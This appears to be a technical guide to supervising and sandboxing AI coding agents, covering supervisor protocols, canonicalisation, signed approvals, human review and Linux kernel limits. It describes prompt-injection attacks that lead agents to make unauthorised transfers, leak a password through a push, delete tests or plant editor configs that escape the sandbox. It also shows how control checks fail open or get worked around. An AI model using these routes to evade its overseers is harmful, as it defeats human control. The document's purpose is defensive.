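The text of a shell command is hard to check because the shell is a programming language. One line can contain several commands, and parts of a command may get their values only when it runs. A pattern meant to catch bad commands will miss some, and one that checks only how a command begins permits whatever follows. Exact matching against a short list of complete commands is more dependable. It would suit the coding agent's tests, since `cargo test` rarely changes, but it doesn't determine which program runs under the name `cargo`.

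A narrower tool, such as `push(repository, branch, commit)`, has typed arguments. The policy checks each argument directly, and the tool's code performs the operation without a shell. Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, which offers agents both `execute_sql` and `execute_sql_readonly`. An agent that just answers questions about data needs only `execute_sql_readonly`, which rejects statements that change data. Stevens relies on Google Cloud's access controls to keep the agent from using `execute_sql`.

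| Rule | What the policy checks | Main weakness | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `bash` | The tool's name | Permits any command | `allow` decisions for commands unrelated to the job |
| Match a pattern | Part of the command | The shell may do something the pattern didn't anticipate | The operating system records a program that no rule was meant to permit |
| Match a list of complete commands | The whole command | Harmless variants don't match | Unnecessary refusals |
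| Narrow tool | Each argument | Someone has to write and maintain the tool | Refusals for jobs that have no tool yet |

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) provides some evidence that broad permission categories can let attacks through. Muruaga's system assigns each tool to a category, such as reading, writing or sending data outside, and restricts how the categories can be combined. One set of tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether the model followed the hidden instructions. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, but 14 of those were in the same category as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event.

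The gap was larger on InjecAgent, another benchmark. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do harm with a single action. The attacks it let through used permitted actions with harmful arguments, and Muruaga leaves checking arguments to other systems.

Even a tool as narrow as `run_tests` doesn't restrict what the tests themselves do, which still takes a sandbox.

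### Reducing equivalent requests to one form

Two requests can mean the same thing but be written differently. A file can have several paths, a Git branch has a short name and a full one, and a missing `force` field may mean the same as `false`. If a request gave a test file's path in an unexpected form, `change-tests` might not match it while the broader `edit-files` did. The supervisor would then allow an edit that a person should have reviewed.

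Canonicalisation avoids this by reducing equivalent requests to one form before the policy checks them. For a push, it might work like this:

```text
Received:   {"tool": "push", "repo": "project", "branch": "fix/failing-test"}
Received:   {"branch": "refs/heads/fix/failing-test", "force": false,
             "repo": "project", "tool": "push"}

Canonical:  {"action":"push","branch":"refs/heads/fix/failing-test",
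             "force":false,"repository":"project"}
```

The policy's own values need the same treatment, so `push-fix` would compare the full name of the branch.

According to Fatmi, before Faramesh computes its hash, it puts the fields in a fixed order, discards the model's explanation of the action, fills in defaults and replaces synonyms such as `prod` with a standard word. The result has seven fields: the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the scope of possible damage, and the context. In a test of 10,000 repetitions, Faramesh produced the same hash every time.

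A canonicaliser can also treat different requests as the same. In Fatmi's sample trace, three requests to send an email have the same hash, although the body of one ends with an extra space. That space doesn't matter in an email, but spaces at the start of a line can affect what Python code does, so each field needs its own rules. Fatmi also counts the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" as equivalent to a structured request. Interpreting a sentence as an action is risky in a security check, and AHP's supervisor doesn't need to do it because events already contain a tool name and arguments.

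The enforcement point should execute the canonical form, never the original. If canonicalisation loses something important, the agent then gets a wrong result, which somebody will probably notice, instead of running an action that the policy never checked. File paths also need a check on the agent's machine, because a remote supervisor can't tell where a link in `/workspace` leads.

### Tying a decision to one action

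In the AHP 2.0 document, a reply to an `ahp/event` request has an `id` and a decision but nothing that identifies the action. If a fault in the agent's software changes the command after the check, the `allow` still looks valid. To prevent this, the supervisor can sign a decision that includes a hash of the canonical action:

```json
{
  "decision": "allow",
  "principal": "coder-3",
  "session_id": "repair-41",
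  "request_id": "req-12",
  "action_sha256": "<hash of the canonical push>",
  "policy_version": "17",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T09:21:00Z"
}
```

Just before it acts, the enforcement point computes the hash of what it is about to do and compares it with the hash in the decision. It refuses to act if the hashes differ, or if the decision has expired or already been used. Faramesh's executor works in much the same way, but its signed decisions also cover the policy version and the state of the system. In Fatmi's tests, the executor refused all 50,000 attempts to act on a decision made under an outdated policy.

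In AHP, the agent's own software would compare the hashes, which would catch a programming error but not hostile code that has taken over the agent. For pushes, a separate service that holds the repository password could check the signed decision instead.

A hash of the request also doesn't cover what the request refers to. A branch might gain another commit between the decision to allow a push and the push itself, so the request should name the commit by its ID, which Git computes from the commit's content and history. A request to edit a file should include the new text and a hash of the file's current contents. A request to run `cargo test` has no short equivalent, because the command's effect depends on the whole project.

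Each approval should work only once. In Yu and colleagues' system, an attempt to change something uses up the user's confirmation even if the attempt fails, because a retry is a new request. For high-impact actions, Muruaga requires a single-use token tied to the exact action, its parameters and the session.

Faramesh is stricter still and executes an action with a given hash only once. In a test with a million copies of one request, it never executed the action twice. Taken literally, that rule would stop the coding agent from running the same tests again after its next edit. Tracking the request ID instead allows the second test run and still prevents an old approval from being reused. For payments, where a repeated request is more likely to be a mistake, the stricter rule may be better.

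### Modified actions

With a `modify` decision, AHP returns the new version of the action in the `modified_payload` field. The 2.0 document doesn't specify whether this replaces the whole original or only the fields it contains. If the supervisor turns off downloads by removing a field and the agent's software merges the two versions, the field stays and the tests run with the network on. The supervisor should therefore return the complete action, and the agent's software should discard the original. The document's sample client can't do this because it drops the new payload.

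The supervisor should also check the modified action against the policy, since a change that satisfies one rule may break another. In the coding agent's policy, a test run with the network off matches `tests-offline`, so the modified action passes. The signed hash has to cover the modified action, and the log should contain both the original and modified versions.

The change also needs to be reported to the model. Otherwise, the model may see a test fail because a download is missing and start repairing code that works. A simpler option is to return `block` with a reason and let the agent propose a new action, as Yu and colleagues' system does. This requires another call to the language model, but the action that runs is then one the agent proposed.

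### Batches

AHP's `ahp/batch` method sends several events together. The reply lists the decisions in the same order, without IDs. Suppose a batch contains an edit to a test file, a test run and a push. If a bug drops the first decision from the reply, the edit receives the `allow` meant for the test run. The agent's software should refuse the whole batch if the number of decisions is wrong. Including a hash of the corresponding event in each decision would also catch a list that has the right length but the wrong order.

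Permission to send a batch shouldn't imply permission for the events in it, so the supervisor has to check each event against the table of message permissions and then against the policy. It makes all these decisions before any action runs, so it can't require the tests to pass before it allows a push in the same batch. If it denies one action, the agent should stop there, because later actions may depend on it. Batches save little time for blocking events, since the model usually needs one result before it can choose the next action.

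### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport (OAP) is a more complete design for action permissions than AHP's. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes its two main parts. A passport is a signed document that lists one agent's capabilities and limits, such as permission to make payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. A policy pack contains the rules for one capability, including which arguments a request must have. Because the limits are in the passport, many agents can share the same rules. The project has published 21 packs.

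A hook in the agent framework asks for a decision before each tool call. The check has six steps:

1. Refuse if the passport isn't active.
2. Refuse if the passport doesn't list the capability.
3. Refuse if there is no policy pack for it.
4. Refuse if the passport's assurance level is too low.
5. Refuse if any rule's condition for refusal is true.
6. Escalate if the passport requires approval, and otherwise allow.

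Every outcome produces a signed record. The assurance levels mostly concern the owner's identity. The highest require a government ID or bank statements, which show who is responsible for an agent but not how it will behave. OAP has no equivalent of `modify` or `defer`, and the reference implementation doesn't yet escalate. OAP also depends on the framework to call the hook, so it has the weaknesses of any check that runs in the agent's process.

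#### The contest

To test the design, APort Technologies ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The contest recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions. At the easiest level, the policy permitted any recipient and high amounts, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model itself declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

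These results are not independent, because the author, Uchibeke, founded APort, which develops the reference implementation. Participants chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed. More seriously, the paper describes the hardest level's policy inconsistently. In one passage the policy has "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would make a perfect score meaningless, but in another it permits transfers to approved recipients within limits.

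The paper's counts support the second description. An agent with no capabilities would have failed at step 2 almost every time. But OAP refused 1,911 requests at the hardest level, and only 1,453 refusals in the whole contest were for an unknown capability, so at least 458 of the 1,911 had another cause. Malformed requests explain only 150 of those.

The contest supports the narrower claim that persuading the model doesn't change the policy's decision. Under either description, it didn't measure how many legitimate transfers the strict policy would have refused.

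Uchibeke also timed 1,000 requests in each of several configurations. The median decision took 53 milliseconds in the cloud service, and 99% took no more than 77. These figures exclude the network trip between the agent and the service. A local version was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it had to launch a Python process. Either delay would add little to a test run by the coding agent if the run takes several seconds.

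### Progent

Outsiders have tested Progent, a similar system for controlling what agents may do. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. To guard against prompt injections that try to widen the rules, a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compares the old rules with the new. If the new rules would permit any call that the old ones refused, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

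Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when they approved every change automatically. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In their tests, a defence that removes whole tools without checking arguments let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer legitimate tasks, which is a further reason to check arguments.

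Two other groups have since run Progent on AgentDojo:

| Test | Author of the rules | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, all four areas | Language model | 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it | About the same with and without Progent |
| Yu and colleagues, banking only | Language model | 46.5% without Progent, 5.6% with it | With no attack, 79.2% without Progent and 62.5% with it |
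| Muruaga, all available areas | People | 0% with Progent | Under attack, banking fell from 68.8% to 59.7% and office tasks from 96.2% to 88.5% |

Both re-runs are from preprints by developers of competing systems, and Muruaga published no data files for the Progent side. Yu and colleagues' figure for lost work is imprecise because the banking area has only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 4 to 31 percentage points. But in both re-runs Progent stopped most or all of the attacks and also prevented some legitimate work, whereas Shi and colleagues found almost no such loss.

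Yu and colleagues trace 12 of the 16 attacks that still succeeded to two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. Rules derived from that request couldn't restrict the recipient, so a payment to the attacker's account passed. Their own system takes its rules from a written policy and pays only accounts that the user has named or paid before. It refused all payments to the attacker in these tasks, but it also refused to pay one of the genuine bills, because its account number appeared only in the bill itself.

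Rules are easier to write for the coding agent because its repository, branch and registry are known before it starts. A person can write the rules in advance, without needing a language model to derive them from each request. The percentages may not carry over to an agent that can run `bash`, though, because AgentDojo's agents have narrow tools such as `send_money` and no shell.

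## Sequences of events, timeouts and human approval

The coding agent's policy applies to each event separately, but some harm results only from a combination of events. Suppose the policy lets the agent read files in `/workspace`, and one of them, `config/staging.env`, contains the password for a test database. A misled agent reads the password, copies it into a source file and pushes the result to its permitted branch. The policy allows every step, but everyone who can read that branch can now see the password.

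| Event | Judged alone | Judged with the session's history |
|---|---|---|
| Read `config/staging.env` | `allow` | `allow`, and record that the session has read a secret |
| Edit `src/login.rs` | `allow` | `allow` |
| Push to `fix/failing-test` | `allow` | `escalate`, because the push may contain the secret |

To make the decisions in the last column, the supervisor needs a stateful policy, which remembers earlier events. The supervisor has to keep this record itself. AHP 2.4 events can include session statistics, such as the number of actions and errors so far, but the example on Docs.rs shows that the agent's side supplies them, so a misreporting agent could keep reporting zero.

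### Counters and cooling-off periods

The simplest kind of memory is a counter, such as the one for the coding agent's hourly download limit. The supervisor has to check and update the counter in one step because, according to Docs.rs, AHP 2.0 lets an agent send a request before receiving a reply to the previous one. If two download requests arrive together when the count is 19 out of 20, a supervisor that checks both against the count before updating it will allow both. The same document suggests that supervisors cache decisions for repeated patterns. A cached `allow` ignores the counter, so the supervisor should cache only decisions that don't depend on history.

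A cooling-off period goes further. After several refusals, the supervisor refuses everything from that agent for a while.

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, combines the two. The protocol (ACP) is a draft standard by a single author, who also ran the tests. It gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. A money transfer starts at 35, and a sensitive resource adds 15. The agent's history can add more:

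- 15 points for at least 3 requests of the same kind in five minutes
- 20 points for more than 10 requests of the same kind in one minute
- 15 points for at least 3 denials in 24 hours

With the standard settings, ACP approves scores up to 39, escalates scores from 40 to 69 and denies anything higher. Three denials within ten minutes start a cooling-off period.

In the main test, one agent sent 500 identical transfers, each with a base score of 35. All had the same timestamp, so every request fell within the counters' time windows. The scoring code approved all 500 when its memory was switched off. With memory on, ACP approved the first 2, escalated the next 8, denied 3 and blocked the other 487 during the cooling-off period. The third request scored 35 + 15 = 50, and the eleventh scored 50 + 20 = 70.

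This test shows that the counters work but not how well they would catch real misuse. Code without memory must give the same answer to 500 identical requests, so the result of the comparison was almost certain in advance. The counters also limit only the rate of requests, so two transfers every five minutes would stay below both limits and still add up to 576 a day. A policy therefore also needs a daily limit. If a reviewer had approved the eight escalated requests, ten transfers would have gone ahead instead of two.

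Existing policy engines can also enforce such limits. Fernandez sent ten transfers to Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine that keeps no history by default, and it allowed all ten. When the caller supplied a running count, it refused requests once the count reached the limit. With this approach, the supervisor has to update the count safely itself.

#### What to count together

Version 2.0 of ACP's scoring rules measured an agent's request rate with a single counter. In one test, 11 harmless reads of public data raised the score of a later transfer from 50 to 70, so ACP denied a request that it should have escalated. Version 3.0 counted requests separately for each combination of agent, operation and resource. The same transfer then scored 50, and ACP still denied the eleventh repeat of a single request.

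The narrower counters track file reads and pushes separately, so ACP wouldn't connect the coding agent's reading of the password with the push that leaks it. Each agent also has its own allowance, so in a test with lower limits, five agents together got ten approvals for the same shared resource. A company-wide limit needs a shared counter.

#### The cost of cooling off

Fernandez also tried ACP with a real language model, DeepSeek-R1 8B. A weather report contained hidden instructions to transfer money, and the model twice tried to follow them. ACP denied both transfers. It then denied a legitimate $50 transfer because the score depended on the type of operation and account but not on the amount or recipient. That third denial locked the agent out for 300 seconds.

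A cooling-off period stops a misled agent from trying one thing after another, but mistaken refusals also count towards triggering it. Anyone who can put text in front of the model may therefore be able to cause an outage by provoking refusals. For the coding agent, a cooling-off period should pause the task and alert a person, who can find out what caused the refusals before the agent resumes.

### Labels that follow data

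A label such as `secret` can make the connection that ACP's counters miss. The supervisor attaches the label to a session when the agent reads sensitive data, and later rules check for it:

```yaml
- id: read-secret
  action: read_file
  when: path == "/workspace/config/staging.env"
  decision: allow
  add_label: secret
- id: push-after-secret
  action: push
  when: session has label "secret"
  decision: escalate
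```

The push now matches both `push-fix` and `push-after-secret`, and the stricter rule sends it to a person.

The label covers the whole session because a language model can repeat, summarise or re-encode anything it has read. Searching the push for the exact password is a useful extra check, but it finds only unaltered copies. Any note the agent saves to memory or file it writes after reading the secret also needs the label, and so does any later session that reads that note or file.

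Labels can spread until they stop useful work. Once the coding agent has read the password, a person must approve every push, even if the fix has nothing to do with the database. It is better to give the password only to the tests, inside their sandbox, and block the agent from reading the file.

Some designs check for a dangerous combination instead of a single label. Uchibeke cites work by Bhattarai and Vu, who identify three parts of that combination: untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. A supervisor could label a session for the first two and refuse outgoing actions only when both labels are present. This would exempt few of the coding agent's sessions, because nearly all of them involve library code that the agent's owners didn't write. Muruaga's restrictions on combining tool categories are similar.

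Labels depend on the supervisor receiving an event for each read. If hostile code in the tests opens `staging.env` itself, the supervisor receives only the event for `cargo test` and adds no label. Limits on outgoing network traffic are the fallback in that case. An operator might discover the failure only when the password turns up somewhere outside, and the log would have no labelled session to explain the leak.

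### When the supervisor is slow or absent

If no decision arrives, the agent's software has to fail closed or fail open. AHP 2.4 returns `block` for a policy error in a batch, but this helps only while the supervisor can still reply.

The client in release 2.3.1 waits ten seconds for a reply by default (Docs.rs). If none arrives, it passes a timeout error to the agent's own code and supplies neither an `allow` nor a `block` (client source, Docs.rs). The agent's developer therefore decides whether the agent fails open or closed. The 2.4 documentation doesn't specify any other behaviour after a timeout. Its sample client fails closed because the error ends the function before the code that would run the command. A developer who catches the error to keep the agent working could easily undo this.

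OAP and ACP both fail closed by default. According to Uchibeke, OAP's operators can choose to fail open during development or migration, and the log records that choice. ACP also refuses an action if it can't write the decision to its log.

Failing open is hard to notice because the agent keeps working and the only sign may be a gap in the supervisor's log. Failing closed is obvious because work stops, but it puts pressure on operators to switch the check off. Operators can find out which happens by stopping the supervisor, requesting a harmless action and checking whether it ran. They should repeat the test with the supervisor frozen instead of stopped, because the code may handle a connection that stays open without a reply differently.

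The right response also depends on the event:

| Event | If no decision arrives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pre_action` | Refuse | The action may be irreversible |
| `pre_prompt` | Refuse | The prompt may send private data to another company's model |
| `confirmation` | Treat as rejected | Silence isn't approval |
| `rate_limit` | Keep waiting | Continuing would defeat the limit |
| `idle` | Don't start background work | Nothing urgent depends on it |
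| `memory_recall`, `context_perception` | Continue without the extra information | The agent loses help but gains no permission |
| `intent_detection`, `planning`, `reasoning` | Continue only if no safety rule depends on the reply | Some supervisors use these replies to restrict the task |
| Notifications | Continue for a short time and store the reports | The action has already happened |

With a stateful policy, allowing even harmless-looking actions while the supervisor is down, such as reading a file in `/workspace`, can cause trouble later. If the agent reads the password during an outage, the supervisor never adds the `secret` label, so it allows the push once it is running again. To prevent this, the agent's software would have to report every action taken during the outage before asking for anything new.

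#### How much delay is acceptable

Suppose the coding agent sends 400 blocking events during one repair, one after another:

| Time per decision | Total delay |
|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 6 seconds |
| 53 milliseconds (OAP's median, without the network) | 21 seconds |
| 250 milliseconds | 100 seconds |
| 10 seconds (every request times out) | 67 minutes |

The first three are tolerable for a task that takes several minutes, but a few timeouts can add more delay than everything else combined. If 1% of the events time out and the rest take 15 milliseconds each, the total rises from 6 seconds to about 46.

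A stateful policy also has to look up its records. Fernandez found that ACP's decision code took under one microsecond with the records in memory. When he added an artificial delay of 5 milliseconds to each lookup, a decision took about 20 milliseconds, because it normally needs four lookups. At that rate, the decisions for 400 events would take about 8 seconds in total.

Retries lengthen the delays during an outage. AHP's settings in 2.3.1 include three retries with a one-second pause, although the stdio client on Docs.rs doesn't use them. If a client did, each event would take 43 seconds to fail (four ten-second attempts and three pauses), and 400 events would take nearly five hours. It is better to pause the whole task and alert the operator after three timeouts in a row, which take 30 seconds without retries.

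### Asking a person

A person can't reliably answer within a ten-second timeout, so the supervisor should return `escalate` immediately and handle the approval separately. AHP leaves most of this to the developer. A workable sequence would be:

1. The supervisor stores the exact action, with its hash, and returns `escalate`.
2. The agent's software pauses the action.
3. A reviewer approves or rejects it through a channel that the agent can't use.
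4. The agent sends the request again.
5. The supervisor compares the new request with the stored hash, checks that the policy and the session's labels still permit it, and uses up the approval.

If nobody answers an approval request by its deadline, the system should refuse it. The agent's software also has to stop the model from working around the pause. In Fernandez's sample code, the model receives the text "pending human review" and can carry on with something else. The coding agent, for example, could make a different change to the same test while the first request is pending.

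#### Habituation

If one repair generates 400 events and the supervisor escalates 5% of them, a reviewer receives 20 approval requests. Ten repairs a day produce 200 requests, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to answer at one minute each. A reviewer who has approved many harmless requests may start to approve new ones without reading them, a danger known as habituation.

Fernandez and Uchibeke help little in estimating this risk. Fernandez counts escalated requests but doesn't measure how people answer them, and OAP's reference implementation doesn't escalate requests. Operators need to measure the risk for their own reviewers.

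The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is checking requests carefully, because 98% approval may be correct if 98% of the requests are fine. The time per answer is more informative, especially if it falls to a second or two for requests that take longer to read. The best test is to add some requests that the reviewer ought to reject, with their actions disabled, and count how many the reviewer approves.

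#### Fewer and clearer requests

Some policies ask for human approval unnecessarily. In one of Fernandez's tests, ten nearly identical requests used slightly different resource names, so the repetition counter never rose. ACP escalated all ten and denied none. A supervisor should group similar requests and pause the task after a set number of escalations, so that a misled agent can't exhaust the reviewer.

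If reviewers always give the same answer to one kind of request, the operator should consider making that answer a rule. Reducing escalations from 5% to 1% would leave four requests per repair, which a person could read properly.

Each request should show what will happen, in words that the supervisor generates from the canonical action:

```text
Agent:    coder-3, session repair-41
Action:   delete /workspace/tests/login_test.rs (41 lines)
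Task:     make this test pass
Rule:     change-tests
Options:  approve once / reject
```

A reviewer can see the problem here immediately, since deleting the test doesn't repair the code. The agent's explanation should come last, if it appears at all, because a misled model may write a persuasive reason for a bad action, and whoever misled it may have supplied the text.

An approval should cover one use only. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA guidance that each dangerous action should need fresh confirmation. An option to "always allow" deletions would save time, but it would also approve the later deletion of a different test. Confirming each dangerous action increases the number of requests, so the operator has to cut routine ones elsewhere.

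### Automated reviewers

A second language model can review requests before they reach a person. It doesn't get tired, but it can make mistakes, and text in the request can mislead it. Uchibeke gives the example of Google's agent development kit, with a small Gemini model as the screen, and warns that an attacker can manipulate the screening model. The risk is greater if the reviewer is the same model as the agent and reads the same material, since the same text may mislead both.

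The evidence he cites is limited. In ceLLMate, a system that confines agents using a web browser, language models chose the right policy more than 94% of the time, and the system blocked all 12 simulated prompt injection attacks. The first figure implies that the models chose the wrong policy up to 6% of the time, but it doesn't measure how often they would misjudge individual actions. Twelve attacks are also too few to establish much, since a system that missed one attack in five would still have about a 7% chance of blocking all 12.

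An automated reviewer can miss harmful requests or wrongly flag harmless ones, and the two errors have different consequences. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company escalates 1,000 requests a day, of which 5 are harmful, and that the reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would send about 24 requests a day to people, four or five of them harmful, and approve one harmful request every two days on average. People would have far fewer requests to read and more reason to read them carefully, but some harmful actions would go ahead without a human check.

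For the coding agent, an automated reviewer could approve small edits to tests, which the operator can reverse. The reviewer should be able to reject a deletion or pass it to a person, but not approve it. It also shouldn't overrule fixed rules, such as a block on pushes to the main branch. If the reviewer fails or returns an unclear answer, the request should go to a person.

### What notifications can't do

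A notification arrives too late for any reviewer to stop the action. If a `post_action` report shows that the tests printed the database password, the supervisor can label the session and escalate the next push. But it can't remove the password from the model's context or recall a copy that the tests have already sent elsewhere.

The agent doesn't wait after sending a notification, so a push request could arrive before the supervisor has processed the notification. When a label or counter depends on the result of an action, the supervisor should hold the agent's next blocking event until it has that result.

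Notifications can also be lost. The source of release 3.2.0 from A3S shows that when A3S Code fails to send a notification, it logs a warning and continues. When it sends notifications in batches, it empties its buffer before checking whether the send succeeded, so one failure loses the whole batch. The supervisor can detect some of these losses by looking for allowed actions with no matching report.

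In the 2.3.1 code on Docs.rs, the AHP client returns `allow` to the agent's software after sending a notification, even though the supervisor has made no decision. A developer who logs that value will record approvals that nobody gave. If an action needs permission, the agent has to send a blocking event before it acts.

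## Limiting files, processes and resources

After the supervisor allows `cargo test`, it gets no report until the tests finish. Meanwhile, hostile code in the project or one of its libraries can read files, start programs and use up memory. The coding agent's machine therefore needs a sandbox that restricts everything the tests start.

### AHP's sandbox object

The AHP 2.0 document on Docs.rs puts five limits in one JSON object called `sandbox`. Its example limits the agent to 1,024 MB of memory, 50% of the processor and the files in `/workspace`. Programs may start other programs to a depth of 3, and they may contact only private network addresses that begin with 10.

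The document claims that the harness "can enforce" these limits, but a remote supervisor only exchanges messages with the agent's machine. Only that machine's kernel can enforce them, because it allocates memory, starts processes and opens files. A program on the machine has to turn each field into a kernel setting before the tests start, and AHP doesn't supply such a program. In the message definitions for release 2.0.2 on Docs.rs, the only settings a supervisor can send are a timeout, a batch size and a maximum depth for events.

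The launcher that already starts the coding agent's commands under the `coder-3-tests` account can also apply the limits. It should read the limits from a file that only an administrator can change. A message could safely lower a limit but should never raise one, because messages reach the launcher through the agent's own software.

| Field | Linux mechanism | What AHP leaves open |
|---|---|---|
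| `max_memory_mb` | Control group (`memory.max`) | Whether swap space on disk counts |
| `max_cpu_percent` | Control group (`cpu.max`) | Half a core or half the machine |
| `allowed_filesystem` | Mount namespace, Landlock | Whether access includes writing, and how programs reach their system files |
| `max_subprocess_depth` | None; `pids.max` is the nearest | Where the count starts |
| `allowed_network` | Network namespace with an egress proxy | Ports and protocols |

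A file limit of `/workspace`, if applied literally, would stop the tests from starting, because `cargo` and the system libraries are in other directories.

### Control groups

A control group is a set of processes that share limits. A new process joins its parent's group, so the limits cover everything the tests start. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, a group inside another can't exceed the outer group's limits. Each limit is set in a file, and the default value is `max`, which means no limit. If the launcher accidentally leaves a limit unset, the tests still run normally and nobody gets a warning.

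#### Memory

When a group reaches `memory.max` and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. That may leave the rest of the test run running in a broken state. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill the whole group instead.

#### Processor time

The file `cpu.max` holds two numbers, the processor time a group may use and the period in which it may use it, both in microseconds. A value of `50000 100000` limits the group to half a core, and `400000 100000` limits it to four cores, or half of an eight-core machine.

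Suppose the tests would keep all eight cores busy for 2 minutes, or 16 core-minutes. They would take 4 minutes with half the machine and 32 minutes with half a core. AHP's "50%" could mean either of these limits, or a share that applies only when other programs compete for the processor, which Linux sets through `cpu.weight`. The systemd service manager counts 100% as one full core, so copying AHP's number into its `CPUQuota` setting gives the tests half a core.

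#### Processes

Linux has no limit on subprocess depth. `pids.max` limits the number of processes and threads in a group, however they are related, and `cgroup.max.depth` limits how deeply groups can nest.

A depth of 3 would also be a poor limit for this job. The shell starts `cargo`, `cargo` starts the compiler, and the compiler starts the linker. If the shell counts as the first level, the linker is the fourth and the build fails. The field is presumably meant to stop programs from multiplying out of control. `pids.max` does that, because the kernel refuses to create another process once the group reaches the limit.

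#### Time and disk space

AHP's object has no field for elapsed time or disk space, and control groups don't limit either one. The launcher has to set its own deadline. When time runs out, it can write `1` to `cgroup.kill`, and the kernel kills every process in the group, including any that the tests are creating at that moment. The operator can limit disk space by giving the build output its own small file system.

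### Mount namespaces, Landlock and seccomp

A mount namespace gives a set of processes its own view of the file system. The launcher can build a view that contains only the compiler, the system libraries and `/workspace`, and make each part read-only or writable. If the launcher leaves a path out, programs in the sandbox get the same error as for a file that doesn't exist.

With Landlock, a program restricts itself before it starts another. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes rules that each grant certain actions, such as reading or writing, on a directory and everything below it. All later child processes inherit the restrictions, and a process can add to them but never remove them. Four details matter to anyone who writes a launcher:

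- Within one set of rules, a narrower rule can't take back what a broader one grants. If one rule makes `/workspace` writable and another makes `/workspace/.ci` readable, `.ci` is writable too. A read-only mount is the simpler way to protect it.
- Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Landlock can't stop a program from connecting to a Unix socket by its path before version 9 of its interface. Salaün's sample code drops any restriction the kernel lacks and carries on, which suits an application that is protecting itself but means that a launcher would fail open. The launcher should require a minimum version and refuse to run the tests below it.
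- By default, the kernel doesn't log refusals for programs that the restricted program starts. The launcher restricts itself and then starts `cargo`, so the operator would find no record of what the tests tried to open. A flag called `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON` turns these records on.
- A process under Landlock's file rules can't change mounts, so the launcher has to set up the mount namespace first.

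Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. A filter can check which call is being made and the numbers passed to it. But a file path reaches the kernel as a memory address, which the filter can't follow, so it can block a program from opening any files but can't block only a particular file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Seccomp is useful for blocking calls that the tests never need, which leaves hostile code with less of the kernel to search for bugs.

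### Settings for the coding agent

The tests and the agent's file-editing tool need different access, so the launcher should start them in separate sandboxes:

| Path | Tests | Editing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and `/workspace/tests` | Read | Read and write |
| `/workspace/target` (build output) | Read and write | None |
| `/workspace/.ci`, `.git` and `.cargo` | Read | Read |
| `/workspace/config/staging.env` | Read | None |
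| `/run/ahp`, logs, private keys, other users' files | None | None |

The supervisor's policy sends the deletion of a test to a person, but hostile code inside a test run could try to delete the file without sending any event. If the source code is read-only, as in the first row, the kernel blocks the deletion. Only the separate service that holds the repository password needs to write to `.git`.

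On a machine with systemd, a simplified service file for the tests might be:

```ini
# /etc/systemd/system/coder-3-tests.service
[Service]
User=coder-3-tests
WorkingDirectory=/workspace
ExecStart=/usr/bin/cargo test --offline

# Files
RootDirectory=/srv/test-root
MountAPIVFS=yes
BindReadOnlyPaths=/workspace
BindPaths=/workspace/target
PrivateTmp=yes

# Processes and network
NoNewPrivileges=yes
SystemCallFilter=@system-service
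PrivateNetwork=yes

# Resources
MemoryMax=4G
MemorySwapMax=0
OOMPolicy=kill
CPUQuota=400%
TasksMax=150
RuntimeMaxSec=600
```

The tests run with `/srv/test-root` as their entire file system. It holds only the compiler and the libraries it needs, so the service file doesn't have to list the supervisor's socket and logs as paths to hide. Such a list would miss any secret stored in a new place.

The operator should base the resource limits on ordinary runs. The kernel records each group's highest use in `memory.peak` and `pids.peak`. Suppose a normal run peaks at 2.6 GB and 100 processes and threads. Adding about half gives the limits in the file, 4 GB and 150. Every such run would be killed under AHP's 1,024 MB limit.

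Each limit fails in its own way:

| Limit reached | What happens to the tests | Where an operator can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | They stop without an ordinary error message | `oom_kill` in `memory.events` |
| Processor time | They run slowly | `nr_throttled` in `cpu.stat` |
| Number of processes | A program can't start another | `max` in `pids.events` |
| Elapsed time | They stop partway | systemd's log |
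| Read-only path | A write fails with an error | The test output |
| System call | The kernel kills the process with the signal SIGSYS | The exit status |

The launcher should pass the cause on to the model. A model that receives only "tests failed" may start to rewrite code that works.

### Configuration files that other programs run

A sandbox restricts programs only while they run inside it, but the files they write remain afterwards. Suppose a misled agent changes a settings file in `/workspace` that lists commands for an editor to run, and the sandbox permits the write. When a developer later opens the project, the editor runs those commands with the developer's account and credentials. The agent's commands have then run outside the sandbox, even though every kernel limit worked. The operator would see nothing unusual in the sandbox, and the only sign might be the changed settings file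 in the project's history.

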